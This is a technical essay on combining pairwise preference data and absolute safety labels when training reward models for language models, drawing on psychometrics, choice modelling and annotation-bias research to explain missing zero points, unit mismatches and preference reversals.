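# What is lost when pairwise preferences and absolute safety labels are trained together

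## Pairwise preferences, safety labels and the reward model

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgment because a reward model can score every output a language model produces during training, while a person needs time to read and judge each one. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although another language model now often supplies the feedback.

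Those judgments take two forms. A pairwise preference is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better or safer than the other. An absolute safety label is a judgment of one response on its own, such as "safe", "unsafe" or a harm rating. Developers who have both kinds of data often use joint training, which means training one model on both, through a single score or through shared layers.

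### From judgments to a trained language model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, human labellers pick the one they prefer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices. In the last phase, the language model, now called the "policy", answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. This keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model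 is accurate.

The reward model is usually a language model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the common design adds a linear layer, or head, that turns the network's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Training on preferences requires two responses at a time, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's open chat models, notes that a finished reward model can score a single response on its own. That score can therefore be mistaken for an absolute grade, even though the model learned to score from comparisons.

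### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. A language model might refuse outright, give a careful partial answer that lists products to keep apart and explains what to do after an accident, or give a full answer that includes a method for filling a room with the gas. Annotators could plausibly judge the three responses as follows.

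| Response | Helpfulness to the user | Harm | Safety label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | lowest | lowest | safe |
| Careful partial answer | middle | middle | safe |
| Full harmful answer | highest | highest | unsafe |

Helpfulness here means only how completely a response does what the user asked, so the worst response ranks first. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. The compliant response ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The study's crowdworkers first labelled each response, using "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

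A safe/unsafe label does not distinguish the refusal from the partial answer, though the difference matters a great deal to the user. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method built around this difference. The reward penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and credits both direct and indirect help. Models trained this way moved from hard refusals towards safe redirections and partial answers. Pairwise comparisons do distinguish the two responses, but they favour the partial answer when judged on helpfulness and the refusal when judged on harm.

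Pairwise comparisons don't show which responses are acceptable. The harm order in the table would be the same if all three responses were safe, or if the annotators had also judged the partial answer unsafe.

Touvron and colleagues collected safety labels alongside their safety comparisons. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 18 percent of the pairs, both were safe in 47 percent, and both were unsafe in 35 percent. Labels alone would not have ranked the responses in the 82 percent of pairs where both had the same label, and comparisons alone would not have distinguished pairs of safe responses from pairs of unsafe ones. The team excluded any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the two kinds of judgment never contradict each other in this dataset, though they may in others.

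### The two loss functions

A loss function measures how badly a model's scores fit a judgment, and training changes the model's weights to reduce it. For comparisons the usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength p and sets the chance that response 1 beats response 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, the fraction simplifies to

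P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood then means minimising, over all the pairs,

−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ belongs to the response that the annotator preferred. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. A lead of 3 for the preferred response gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05.

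A classification loss applies the same function to one score. If high scores stand for safety, the model's probability that a response is safe is σ(r). The loss is −log σ(r) when the annotator labels the response "safe" and −log σ(−r) when the label is "unsafe". A score of 0 now means that the response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe according to the model, which gives the scale a zero point. For numerical ratings, developers often use the squared difference between score and rating as the loss instead.

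Dai and colleagues connect the two losses by treating a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a score of 0. (Their scores measure harm, so the signs are reversed.) Both losses are then Bradley–Terry losses. They differ in that a pairwise preference compares a response with another response to the same prompt, whose score can change, while a label compares it with the same fixed score for every prompt.

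For example, suppose a safety reward model scores the refusal 2, the partial answer 1 and the full answer −2, and we then add 5 to each score.

| Judgment | Loss at scores 2, 1, −2 | Loss at scores 7, 6, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is safer than partial answer | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Partial answer is safer than full answer | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Refusal is safer than full answer | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Refusal is safe | 0.127 | 0.001 |
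| Partial answer is safe | 0.313 | 0.002 |
| Full answer is unsafe | 0.127 | 3.049 |

Adding 5 to every score leaves the comparison losses unchanged, because the 5 cancels in every difference, but it does change the label losses. The model's predicted probability that the full harmful answer is safe rises from 12 percent to 95 percent, and the loss on that label rises to about 24 times its earlier value.

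### The prompt offset

The added 5 is a prompt offset, an amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that adding one constant to every score leaves every winning probability unchanged, so comparisons do not determine the scores without a further constraint. In reward modelling, annotators compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on choosing among responses to different prompts, writes the shifted reward as r(x,y) + c(x), for prompt x and response y. The Bradley–Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt do not depend on c, but a regression loss on ratings does, and it pulls the model's average score for each prompt towards the average of the ratings.

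The offset is harmless for much of RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. That policy weights each response by its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the KL penalty, then divides by the sum of the weights for that prompt. An offset multiplies every weight and the sum by the same factor, which cancels.

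A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), removes the offset even more directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes how GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The scores 2, 1 and −2 become 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37, and adding 5 to each score, which gives 7, 6 and 3, produces the same results. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) relies on the same cancellation when it averages a response's rewards under two versions of a prompt.

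The offset no longer cancels when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold. Touvron and colleagues trained their policy on the safety model's score whenever the prompt carried a risk tag or that score, expressed as a probability, fell below 0.15. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score. If the prompt about cleaning products had carried no tag, the policy would have been trained on the safety score for the full answer at its original probability of 0.12, but on the helpfulness score at 0.95. Dai and colleagues likewise maximise helpfulness while keeping the harm score at or below a fixed limit. In both designs, an error in the offset changes which responses count as dangerous without changing accuracy on comparisons.

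A model trained on comparisons does not necessarily end up with arbitrary offsets. Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that their reward models were well calibrated to the ratings overall, despite being trained with a pairwise ranking loss. But a model can be well calibrated on average across many prompts and still give scores that are too high or too low on individual prompts, and the pairwise loss does not rule this out.

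### Three meanings of "trained together"

Developers who say that they train on preferences and labels together may be doing any of three different things.

One approach is to convert one kind of judgment into the other and train on a single format. According to the RLHF textbook, the most common practice with ratings is to keep only which response scored higher. In the running example, the labels yield two pairs, with the refusal and the partial answer each preferred to the full answer, but no ranking between the refusal and the partial answer. *PaTaRM* (2025) does the reverse, using pairwise data without absolute scores to train a model that scores single responses.

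Converting labels to pairs removes the prompt's general level, and whether that is a loss depends on what the level contains. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, treat it as a nuisance. They assume that the true reward is a learnable part plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt, and they compare regression on the ratings with regression on differences between ratings. Taking differences removes the bias that the prompt term causes, but it can make the estimates noisier, and for linear models neither method is always better. They judge the methods by how well a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, which the prompt term doesn't affect. But a developer may need that term to decide whether any of the responses is safe enough to send.

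Another practice keeps both formats and trains one score with two losses. The cost model of Dai and colleagues, which scores harm, is trained to minimise the sum of a comparison loss and a classification loss. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reuses that sum for its harm score. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, by Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University and Meta, applies both losses to the log-odds between the words "safe" and "unsafe". Unusually, its comparisons are between a stricter and a more lenient wording of a safety rule for the same conversation, rather than between two responses.

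The remaining practice gives each kind of judgment its own output. Several heads on one shared network produce separate scores, so no single score has to satisfy both losses, although both losses still change the shared layers. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, has one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It trains the heads on absolute scores with a squared error and the final reward on comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss, weighting the two losses equally. The design therefore also borrows from the two-loss approach.

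### Format and subject

In practice, comparisons usually concern helpfulness and labels usually concern harm. *DeepSeek-R1*, a typical example, trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs and a separate safety reward model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels for responses to 106,000 prompts. If someone merged two such datasets to train one reward model and the policy began to refuse too much, the cause could be the mismatch of formats or the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the running example, a helpfulness comparison that ranks the full answer above the refusal conflicts with the safety labels, but it would conflict just as much with a comparison about harm.

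Developers usually collect pairwise preferences for helpfulness and absolute labels for safety, but some depart from this convention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on expert comparisons. Dai and colleagues also found that mixing subjects lowers annotator agreement even when the format stays the same. Agreement was 69 percent for helpfulness and 67 percent for safety, but 62 percent when they asked for one overall preference. Isolating any harm from the format itself therefore requires an experiment that asks annotators both kinds of question about the same subject.

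Each way of combining pairwise preferences with absolute safety labels may discard or distort information. Converting one format to the other may discard a response's absolute level or the order of two responses with the same label, or it may invent one of them. Training a single score with two losses may force a compromise between the gaps between scores that fit the comparisons and the position on the scale that fits the labels. Separate heads avoid that compromise in the output, but the shared layers may still fit one kind of judgment at the expense of the other.

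## The zero point and unit that the two kinds of data do not share

Psychologists had to combine comparisons with absolute judgments long before reward models existed. They found that comparisons alone determine neither the zero point nor the unit of a scale. Absolute judgments can supply a zero point, but they have their own unit. Psychologists and market researchers have since developed ways to estimate how the two units are related and to test whether both kinds of data fit on a common scale.

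### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an object varies from one occasion to the next. Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, writes each impression as a fixed mean plus a random part. Of two objects, the person chooses the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the random parts follow normal distributions, then

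P(1 beats 2) = Φ((u₁ − u₂)/s),

where u₁ and u₂ are the means, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In full, s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the two impressions and ρ is their correlation. This has more unknowns than any set of comparisons can settle, so analysts usually adopt Thurstone's "Case V", which gives every pair the same s. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, point out that replacing the normal curve with a logistic one turns Case V into the Bradley–Terry model, and that the two give similar results.

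In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalls applying the equation to the relative seriousness of criminal offences. That study is an early counterpart of asking annotators which of two responses is more harmful.

Comparisons fix neither the zero point nor the unit of the scale. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows formally that multiplying every value and every random part by the same positive number leaves each choice unchanged. Analysts therefore pick a unit by convention. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set s to 1.48, so that 75 percent of observers prefer the better of two images one unit apart. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of one unit corresponds to 73 percent.

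Under either convention, the unit depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose a developer replaces hurried annotators with careful ones, and the share who pick the safer of two responses rises from 73 to 88 percent. The fitted gap between the two responses doubles from 1 to 2, although they have not changed.

### Recovering the zero point

*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004), also by Böckenholt, describes the missing zero point, or origin, as the one problem that all comparative methods share. It presents three methods that may recover the origin using nested model comparison, in which an analyst fits a general model and a restricted version of it, then checks how much the restriction worsens the fit.

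Any method of locating the zero point has to add information that choices between single options lack. Thurstone and Lyle Jones found one source in 1957, when they proposed what they called a rational origin. As Böckenholt explains, the origin becomes identifiable once people also compare options bundled in pairs. Suppose ordinary comparisons place a gift of a pen at 0, a lamp at 1 and a dictionary at 2, each plus an unknown constant k. If people are then evenly split between the dictionary and the pen and lamp together, and values add up, then (0 + k) + (1 + k) = 2 + k. Because k appears twice on one side and once on the other, it no longer cancels. It must equal 1, so the three gifts are worth 1, 2 and 3.

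The method assumes that the values of separate responses add up, which is doubtful for harmful text. Two responses that give the same recipe for a poison are hardly twice as harmful as one. The method also puts its zero point at no harm at all, whereas a safety label marks the point at which harm becomes unacceptable. A developer may want to allow a careful answer about cleaning products even if it carries a little risk.

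An object with a known value can also anchor a scale. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give every undistorted reference image a quality of 0, so distorted versions get negative scores. In *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024), participants judged differences between the feelings that pictures evoked and rated each picture on a scale that started at "the picture evokes no pleasure". The study used these ratings only to estimate how far the weakest picture was from zero, so the error was small as long as that picture evoked almost no feeling. A safety dataset would similarly need a response that annotators agreed was near the safety threshold.

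### Ipsative scores

Suppose a personality questionnaire asks people to rank four statements about themselves and awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Everyone's total is 6, whether all four statements fit well or none does. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that each score is relative to the person's own average. Bürkner (2022) traces the problem to classical scoring, which counts how often a person endorses each item and so constrains the mean of that person's scores.

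Ipsative scores can show that sociability is someone's strongest trait, but not that this person is more sociable than somebody else, even if sociability is the other person's weakest trait. Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, accepts these scores for describing one individual but not for comparing individuals, and cites evidence that they cause problems in selection decisions.

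In reward modelling, the prompt takes the place of the person. Suppose one prompt gets three harmless answers about baking bread, and another gets three answers that explain how to make a poison. If annotators compare answers only within each set and find the same gaps in harm, both sets may get safety scores of 1, 0 and −1. The least harmful poison recipe then outscores two of the three answers about bread. The rewards that GRPO computes are also ipsative, since the mean of each group is always 0. Such scores mislead anyone who pools them across prompts to choose a safety threshold or to find the most dangerous 1 percent of outputs.

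Brown also shows that comparisons can reveal a person's general level if the analyst uses a better model than counting. Let the appeal of statement i to a person with trait level θ be μᵢ + λᵢθ, plus noise, where μᵢ is the statement's average appeal and λᵢ measures how strongly it reflects the trait. The difference in appeal between statements i and k contains the term (λᵢ − λₖ)θ, which vanishes when the two statements reflect the trait equally, so the choice carries no information about θ. Otherwise, enough choices will locate the person on a scale that is the same for everyone.

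Something similar could happen across prompts. Adding a warning might make a dangerous answer much safer and a bread recipe no safer, so the strength of the preference for the version with the warning would carry information about the prompt. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it could learn these patterns, which may help explain why Touvron and colleagues found good overall calibration after pairwise training. Even if it did, the comparisons would not show where annotators draw the line between safe and unsafe.

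### A model with two units and a threshold

Let u be the harm in a response. When annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, suppose they judge the first more harmful with probability

σ(b(u₁ − u₂)),

and when they label a single response, suppose they call it harmful with probability

σ(a(u − t)).

Here t is the threshold, the level of harm at which half of the labels are "harmful". The numbers a and b measure how sharply the judgments in each format change with a difference in harm, so they set the two units.

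*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses the same structure, with normal instead of logistic curves, to choose the best candidates from a large pool. Like Dai and colleagues, Goldberger and Rudi treat an absolute judgment as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold, but they give ratings and comparisons separate precisions. If we multiply all the values and the threshold by some number and divide both precisions by it, every probability stays the same. The data can therefore determine the ratio b/a but not a and b separately, so an analyst may set b to 1 and estimate the rest.

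Joint training with one score and the two standard losses, as in the cost model of Dai and colleagues, sets a = b and uses a single t for every prompt and rater. Thurstone's account gives no reason to expect equal units. Comparing two responses involves two variable impressions, while labelling one response involves one impression and a threshold. If all impressions vary independently by the same amount and the threshold is fixed, a comparison has √2 times as much noise as a label, and b/a is about 0.71. The units are equal only if the threshold varies as much as an impression does.

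Thresholds vary between people. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022), which analyses grant panel decisions, notes that one judge's 5 out of 10 may be another's 7. Goldberger and Rudi count uncertainty about the threshold as part of a rating's noise. If strict and lenient annotators label the same responses, pooling their labels flattens the curve and lowers *a*. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict annotator is strict about both responses.

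When t instead varies between prompts, a reward model can absorb the variation in the prompt offset. The model will then fit the labels well, but a score of 1 will stand for different amounts of harm on different prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose many annotators label two responses, A and B, and call A harmful 90 percent of the time and B 50 percent of the time. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of σ, so the logits are 2.2 and 0, a gap of 2.2. If comparisons had the same unit as labels, annotators would judge A more harmful than B in 90 percent of comparisons. If they do so in only 73 percent, which is a logit of 1, then b/a is 1/2.2, or about 0.45.

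Suppose annotators also label a response C harmful 10 percent of the time and judge B more harmful than C in 73 percent of comparisons. The next table shows the best fit of a single score to equal numbers of each kind of judgment, both with a = b and with their ratio free to vary.

| Judgment | Observed | Fit with a = b | Fit with b/a = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is harmful | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |
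| B is harmful | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C is harmful | 10% | 18.5% | 10% |
| A is more harmful than B | 73% | 81.5% | 73% |
| B is more harmful than C | 73% | 81.5% | 73% |

With equal units, fitting the labels moves the scores apart and fitting the comparisons moves them together, so the model ends up underconfident about the labels and overconfident about the comparisons. One extra parameter eliminates both errors. A test of pairwise accuracy would not detect them, because the model still ranks all three responses correctly.

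Estimating that parameter takes more labels than most safety datasets have for a single response. If every annotator calls a response harmful, the estimated logit is infinite, so a developer can conclude only that the response is far above the threshold. Even with 100 labels each for A and B and 100 comparisons between them, the 95 percent interval for b/a is about 0.2 to 0.7. A developer would have to pool data from many responses, including borderline ones that annotators disagree on, and collect both labels and comparisons for at least some of them.

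Goldberger and Rudi offer a shortcut for setting the parameters. An analyst fixes the spread of true values, then supplies the chance that a comparison of two random items matches their true order, the chance that a rating is correct, and the share of items that receive a thumbs-up. In their model, when true values have a standard deviation of 1, a comparison precision of 1 means that 80 percent of comparisons are correct, and 0.5 means 70 percent. The shortcut is harder to use for safety because nobody has a list of true harm values to check annotators against.

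### The Swait–Louviere test

A low value of b/a in the example could mean that annotators perceive the same harm in both formats but compare less consistently than they label, or that they judge something different when they compare. In 1993 the choice researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a likelihood-ratio test that distinguishes these two explanations. They designed it for two sets of choices that depend on the same K coefficients, such as the weights people give to price and quality.

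1. Fit a separate model to each dataset and add the two maximised log-likelihoods. Call the sum L(separate).
2. Fit both datasets together with one set of coefficients, but let the ratio of their units vary. Call the log-likelihood L(ratio).
3. Compute 2 × [L(separate) − L(ratio)] and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the result is significant, the datasets differ in more than their unit, and the test stops here.
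4. Otherwise, fit both datasets together again with the ratio fixed at 1. Call the log-likelihood L(equal).
5. Compute 2 × [L(ratio) − L(equal)] and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the result is significant, the units differ.

Labels and comparisons of n responses to one prompt both measure the n − 1 gaps between the responses. Testing whether the two sets of gaps differ only in their units requires fitting one ratio, which leaves n − 2 degrees of freedom. With two responses there are none left, because some ratio will fit any result in which both formats put the responses in the same order. A single pair therefore cannot show that a difference in units is the right explanation.

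With 100 judgments of each kind in the table, a free ratio fits perfectly, so the first statistic is 0. The second statistic is 19.8, above the 5 percent critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects equal units. If annotators had judged B more harmful than C in 95 percent of comparisons instead of 73 percent, the gap between A and B would still imply a ratio of 0.45, but the gap between B and C would imply 1.34. The first statistic would then be about 7.8, also above 3.84, and no choice of units would reconcile the two formats.

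Bradley and Daly (1994) applied the same idea within surveys in *Use of the logit scaling approach*. They let the amount of unexplained variation differ between types of data to test for fatigue and for effects of ranking order. A developer could likewise check whether annotators' unit changes over a long shift.

The test assumes that judgments are independent, but they are not if each annotator contributes hundreds of them. With a very large dataset, it will also reject equality when the difference is too small to matter. The estimated ratio and the errors in predicted probabilities caused by ignoring it are more useful than the test result alone.

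### Anchored best–worst scaling

Market researchers lack a zero point when they use best–worst scaling, or MaxDiff, which Louviere developed in the late 1980s. Respondents see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. Orme (2009), in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, writes that the method is much more precise than standard rating scales and avoids differences in how people use them. But someone who likes every item can give the same answers as someone who dislikes them all. "Anchored" versions add questions about whether the items are acceptable.

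Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers (2021), in *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling*, compared four such questions. After each set of three items, one group of respondents said whether all, some or none were acceptable, a second said how many were, and a third judged only the item they had picked as neither best nor worst. A fourth group judged each item separately at the end. In the first study, 496 people considered donating to nine organisations, with real money for some of their choices. In the second, which left out the item-by-item question, 306 people considered nine ways of protecting the environment.

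In both studies the relative scores average zero, so on those scores alone the two sets of items look much the same. The threshold questions showed that the average respondent would probably donate to only two of the nine organisations but adopt all nine environmental actions. Every version of the question gave this result.

That agreement surprised the researchers, because in ordinary choice experiments the threshold can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They cite studies in which respondents chose "none of these" twice as often when it was a separate question after a forced choice. A developer who adds a safety label to an existing comparison task shouldn't assume the threshold will match the one from a separate labelling task.

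Beisecker and colleagues recommend asking about the middle item. In the first study, 55 percent of respondents asked this question never contradicted themselves about what was acceptable, compared with 24 percent of those who counted the acceptable items. In the second study, the figures were 52 and 18 percent. The difference may be partly because people who judge one item per set have fewer chances to contradict themselves. In simulations, the middle-item question recovered the true thresholds less accurately than the count did.

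Their statistical model estimates a separate threshold t for each respondent, which joint training of a reward model normally does not do. But the statistical model uses the same coefficient for an item's score in the threshold question and in the best–worst choices, so it assumes that a = b in the notation above.

### Ratings and comparisons of image quality

Researchers who study image compression ask people either to rate distorted images or to say which of two looks better. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimated the relation between the units of these two kinds of data. Their model treats a rating as a linear function of the same underlying quality that drives comparisons, with its own slope, intercept and noise. A parameter c gives the standard deviation of people's impressions in the rating task relative to the comparison task, so ratings are noisier when c is above 1. One maximum-likelihood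 fit estimates the quality scores and all the parameters.

The estimate of c was 1.5 for a set of compressed videos, 1.24 for TID2013 (a collection of more than 3,000 distorted images), and 0.8 for LIVE (another image collection). If a fixed threshold turned such ratings into labels, b/a would equal c/√2, so a ratio from one dataset may not hold for another, even within a single field.

The team also reanalysed four sets of judgments with known right answers. The last three columns give the root-mean-square error of the resulting scores, where lower is better.

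| Task | c | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.91 | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| People's ages from photographs | 0.76 | 0.442 | not possible | 0.388 |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 1.74 | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 0.81 | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |

Combining the formats gave the lowest error for distances and ages, though the combined fits also used more data. For piano notes and spelling, the better format alone beat the combination, slightly in one case and clearly in the other, so estimating the unit does not guarantee that adding the noisier judgments will help.

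The entry for ages is the most relevant to reward models. Comparisons alone could not produce a scale because the photographs fell into groups that no comparison linked. Preference data have the same structure, with each prompt forming its own group. Adding ratings connected the groups. In a simulation with ten observers, combining ratings and comparisons gave an error of 0.207, even though the comparisons fell into two unconnected groups and a fifth of the ratings were missing. Fully connected comparisons gave 0.200 in about the same annotation time, and a complete set of ratings gave 0.367 in half the time.

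Comparisons between groups can also connect them. To merge TID2013 with LIVE, the team collected 946 comparisons between images from the two collections. For a safety dataset, this would mean asking which of two responses to different prompts is more harmful. Such comparisons may be harder to make. In an experiment with ten participants, the harder comparisons, between different pictures, took an average of 3.9 seconds and the easier ones took 3.3, but neither the times nor the estimated noise differed significantly. Comparisons across prompts would remove the separate offsets and leave a single unknown constant, which labels could then determine.

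Image quality is a favourable case, because people judge degradation from a perfect original in both tasks. Ratings and comparison scores were almost linearly related, except for a few of the worst images in TID2013, which were placed lower by comparisons than by ratings. Harm has no equivalent of the perfect original, and a single number may not capture both a privacy violation and instructions for a weapon.

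### When no common scale exists

Pairwise preferences and safety labels can be put on a common scale if both follow the two-parameter model. Once an analyst has estimated b/a and t, a comparison score converts to a label score with one multiplication and one subtraction, much as Celsius converts to Fahrenheit. Labels and comparisons can then reinforce each other. Goldberger and Rudi describe four items for which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to D. A later rating of B changes the estimates for all four because the comparisons link them. Similarly, a "safe" label on the careful partial answer about cleaning products would also raise the estimated safety of the refusal that annotators had judged safer.

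The word is accurate when the data fail the first part of the Swait–Louviere test and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. If annotators label A harmful more often than B but judge B more harmful when they see the two side by side, no positive value of b/a will fit both results, because changing the unit can't reverse their order. This can happen when the format changes what annotators pay attention to.

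Even where a common scale exists, the threshold t can change, because it depends on the developer's safety policy as well as on the annotators. A stricter policy lowers t without making any response more harmful, so a developer who tightens the policy needs new labels to locate the new threshold. The old comparisons remain usable if the policy changed only how much harm is acceptable. If it changed what counts as harm, the values of u have also changed, and the developer needs new comparisons too.

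## How the form of the question changes the judgment

Changing the question sometimes reverses the order in which people rank two responses, often in a predictable direction, whereas changing the unit can't. The classic experiments used gambles, second-hand books and surveys, so they show only what could go wrong with safety judgments. More recent experiments with language-model responses give a rough idea of how often these problems occur.

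### Preference reversals

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of gambles with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the first gamble had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the second had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average the first pays $3.95 and the second $3.94. The students chose one gamble from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likelier win. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the likelier win, and 144 never did.

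Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, because both are in dollars, and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets give the odds more weight. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that poor incentives caused the effect, but they replicated it with real money.

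Something similar could happen when annotators judge harm. An annotator who rates severity from 0 to 10 may think first of the worst thing an answer could lead to, while one who picks the safer of two answers may think about how likely anyone is to act on each one.

### Joint and separate evaluation

Pricing an option differs from choosing between two in the form of the answer and in how many options the person sees. Christopher Hsee's 1996 experiments varied only the number of options seen. Hsee asked students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary and to say how much they would pay. Some students saw one of two dictionaries, and others saw both.

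| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate on their own. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is plainly a defect. The number of entries therefore matters little until people can compare the two dictionaries.

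In the example about cleaning products, suppose one answer calmly gives exact quantities and another uses alarming language but contains nothing a poisoner could use. An annotator who sees only the second answer might label it unsafe because of its tone. If the same annotator saw both answers together, the second's lack of usable detail would be obvious. The labels and the comparison would conflict, even though the annotator understood both questions and answered them honestly.

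Neither format always produces the right judgment. A buyer who sees both dictionaries probably chooses better, since a dictionary with twice as many entries is more useful. But comparing two things can also exaggerate a difference that would never matter to someone who had only one of them, and a chatbot's user usually sees one answer.

### Context effects on ratings and choices

Even an annotator who sees one response at a time remembers the previous ones. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that a rating is a compromise between two principles:

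J = wR + (1 − w)F.

In the "range-frequency" model, people try to use the whole scale and to use each part of it about equally often. The model predicts an item's rating from a weighted average of R and F. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the set, from 0 to 1, and F is the share of the other items that fall below it. The weight on R, w, is often close to one half.

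Suppose a response has a harm level of 5, and the other responses in its batch have levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Then R is 0.5, F is 0.8, and with equal weights J is 0.65, or 4.9 on a seven-point scale. If the other levels are 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10, R is still 0.5 but F is 0.2, so J falls to 0.35, or 3.1 on the same scale. A developer who labeled ratings of 4 and above "unsafe" would label the response unsafe in the first batch but not in the second. Parducci later found this pattern in moral judgments. People condemned the same misdeeds more harshly when the others on the list were mild.

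The order within each batch stays the same, so a developer who knew what each annotator had seen could in principle correct the ratings. Most safety datasets don't record this, and the mix of responses changes over time. Dai and colleagues collected data in three rounds, each time from the latest version of their model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53 percent before training to 2.5 percent after the last round. Annotators on such a project see fewer and fewer harmful responses, and may start to call milder ones unsafe. David Levari and colleagues demonstrated this effect with faces in 2018. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to count neutral ones as threatening.

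Choices also depend on what other options are available. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a third option can make people switch between the first two. In a well-known version that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, 36 percent of people offered $6 or an elegant pen took the pen. When the researchers added a less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the share who took the elegant pen rose to 46 percent.

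Such a decoy can't affect a comparison of only two responses, but it may affect annotators who rank several at once. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges for this effect in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They had two of Meta's Llama 3 models rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one response to see whether the order of the other two changed. When the replaced response came last in the list, the order reversed in 7 percent of cases for the larger model and 10.5 percent for the smaller one. When it came first, the figures were 13.5 and 17 percent. Some of these reversals may be random, since a judge can rank the same responses differently on a second try. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random reversals but not systematic ones, because it gives each response a single strength that doesn't depend on the other responses.

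### Ratings and rankings of values

Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick (1985) compared ratings and rankings in a national survey of Americans. Both formats asked which of 13 qualities, such as honesty, obedience and good judgment, are important in a child. On average, the two formats put the qualities in much the same order, but they differed in how individuals' answers were correlated. In the rankings, parents seemed to fall along a line from valuing self-direction to valuing conformity. The ratings did not show the same opposition, because a parent could rate both highly.

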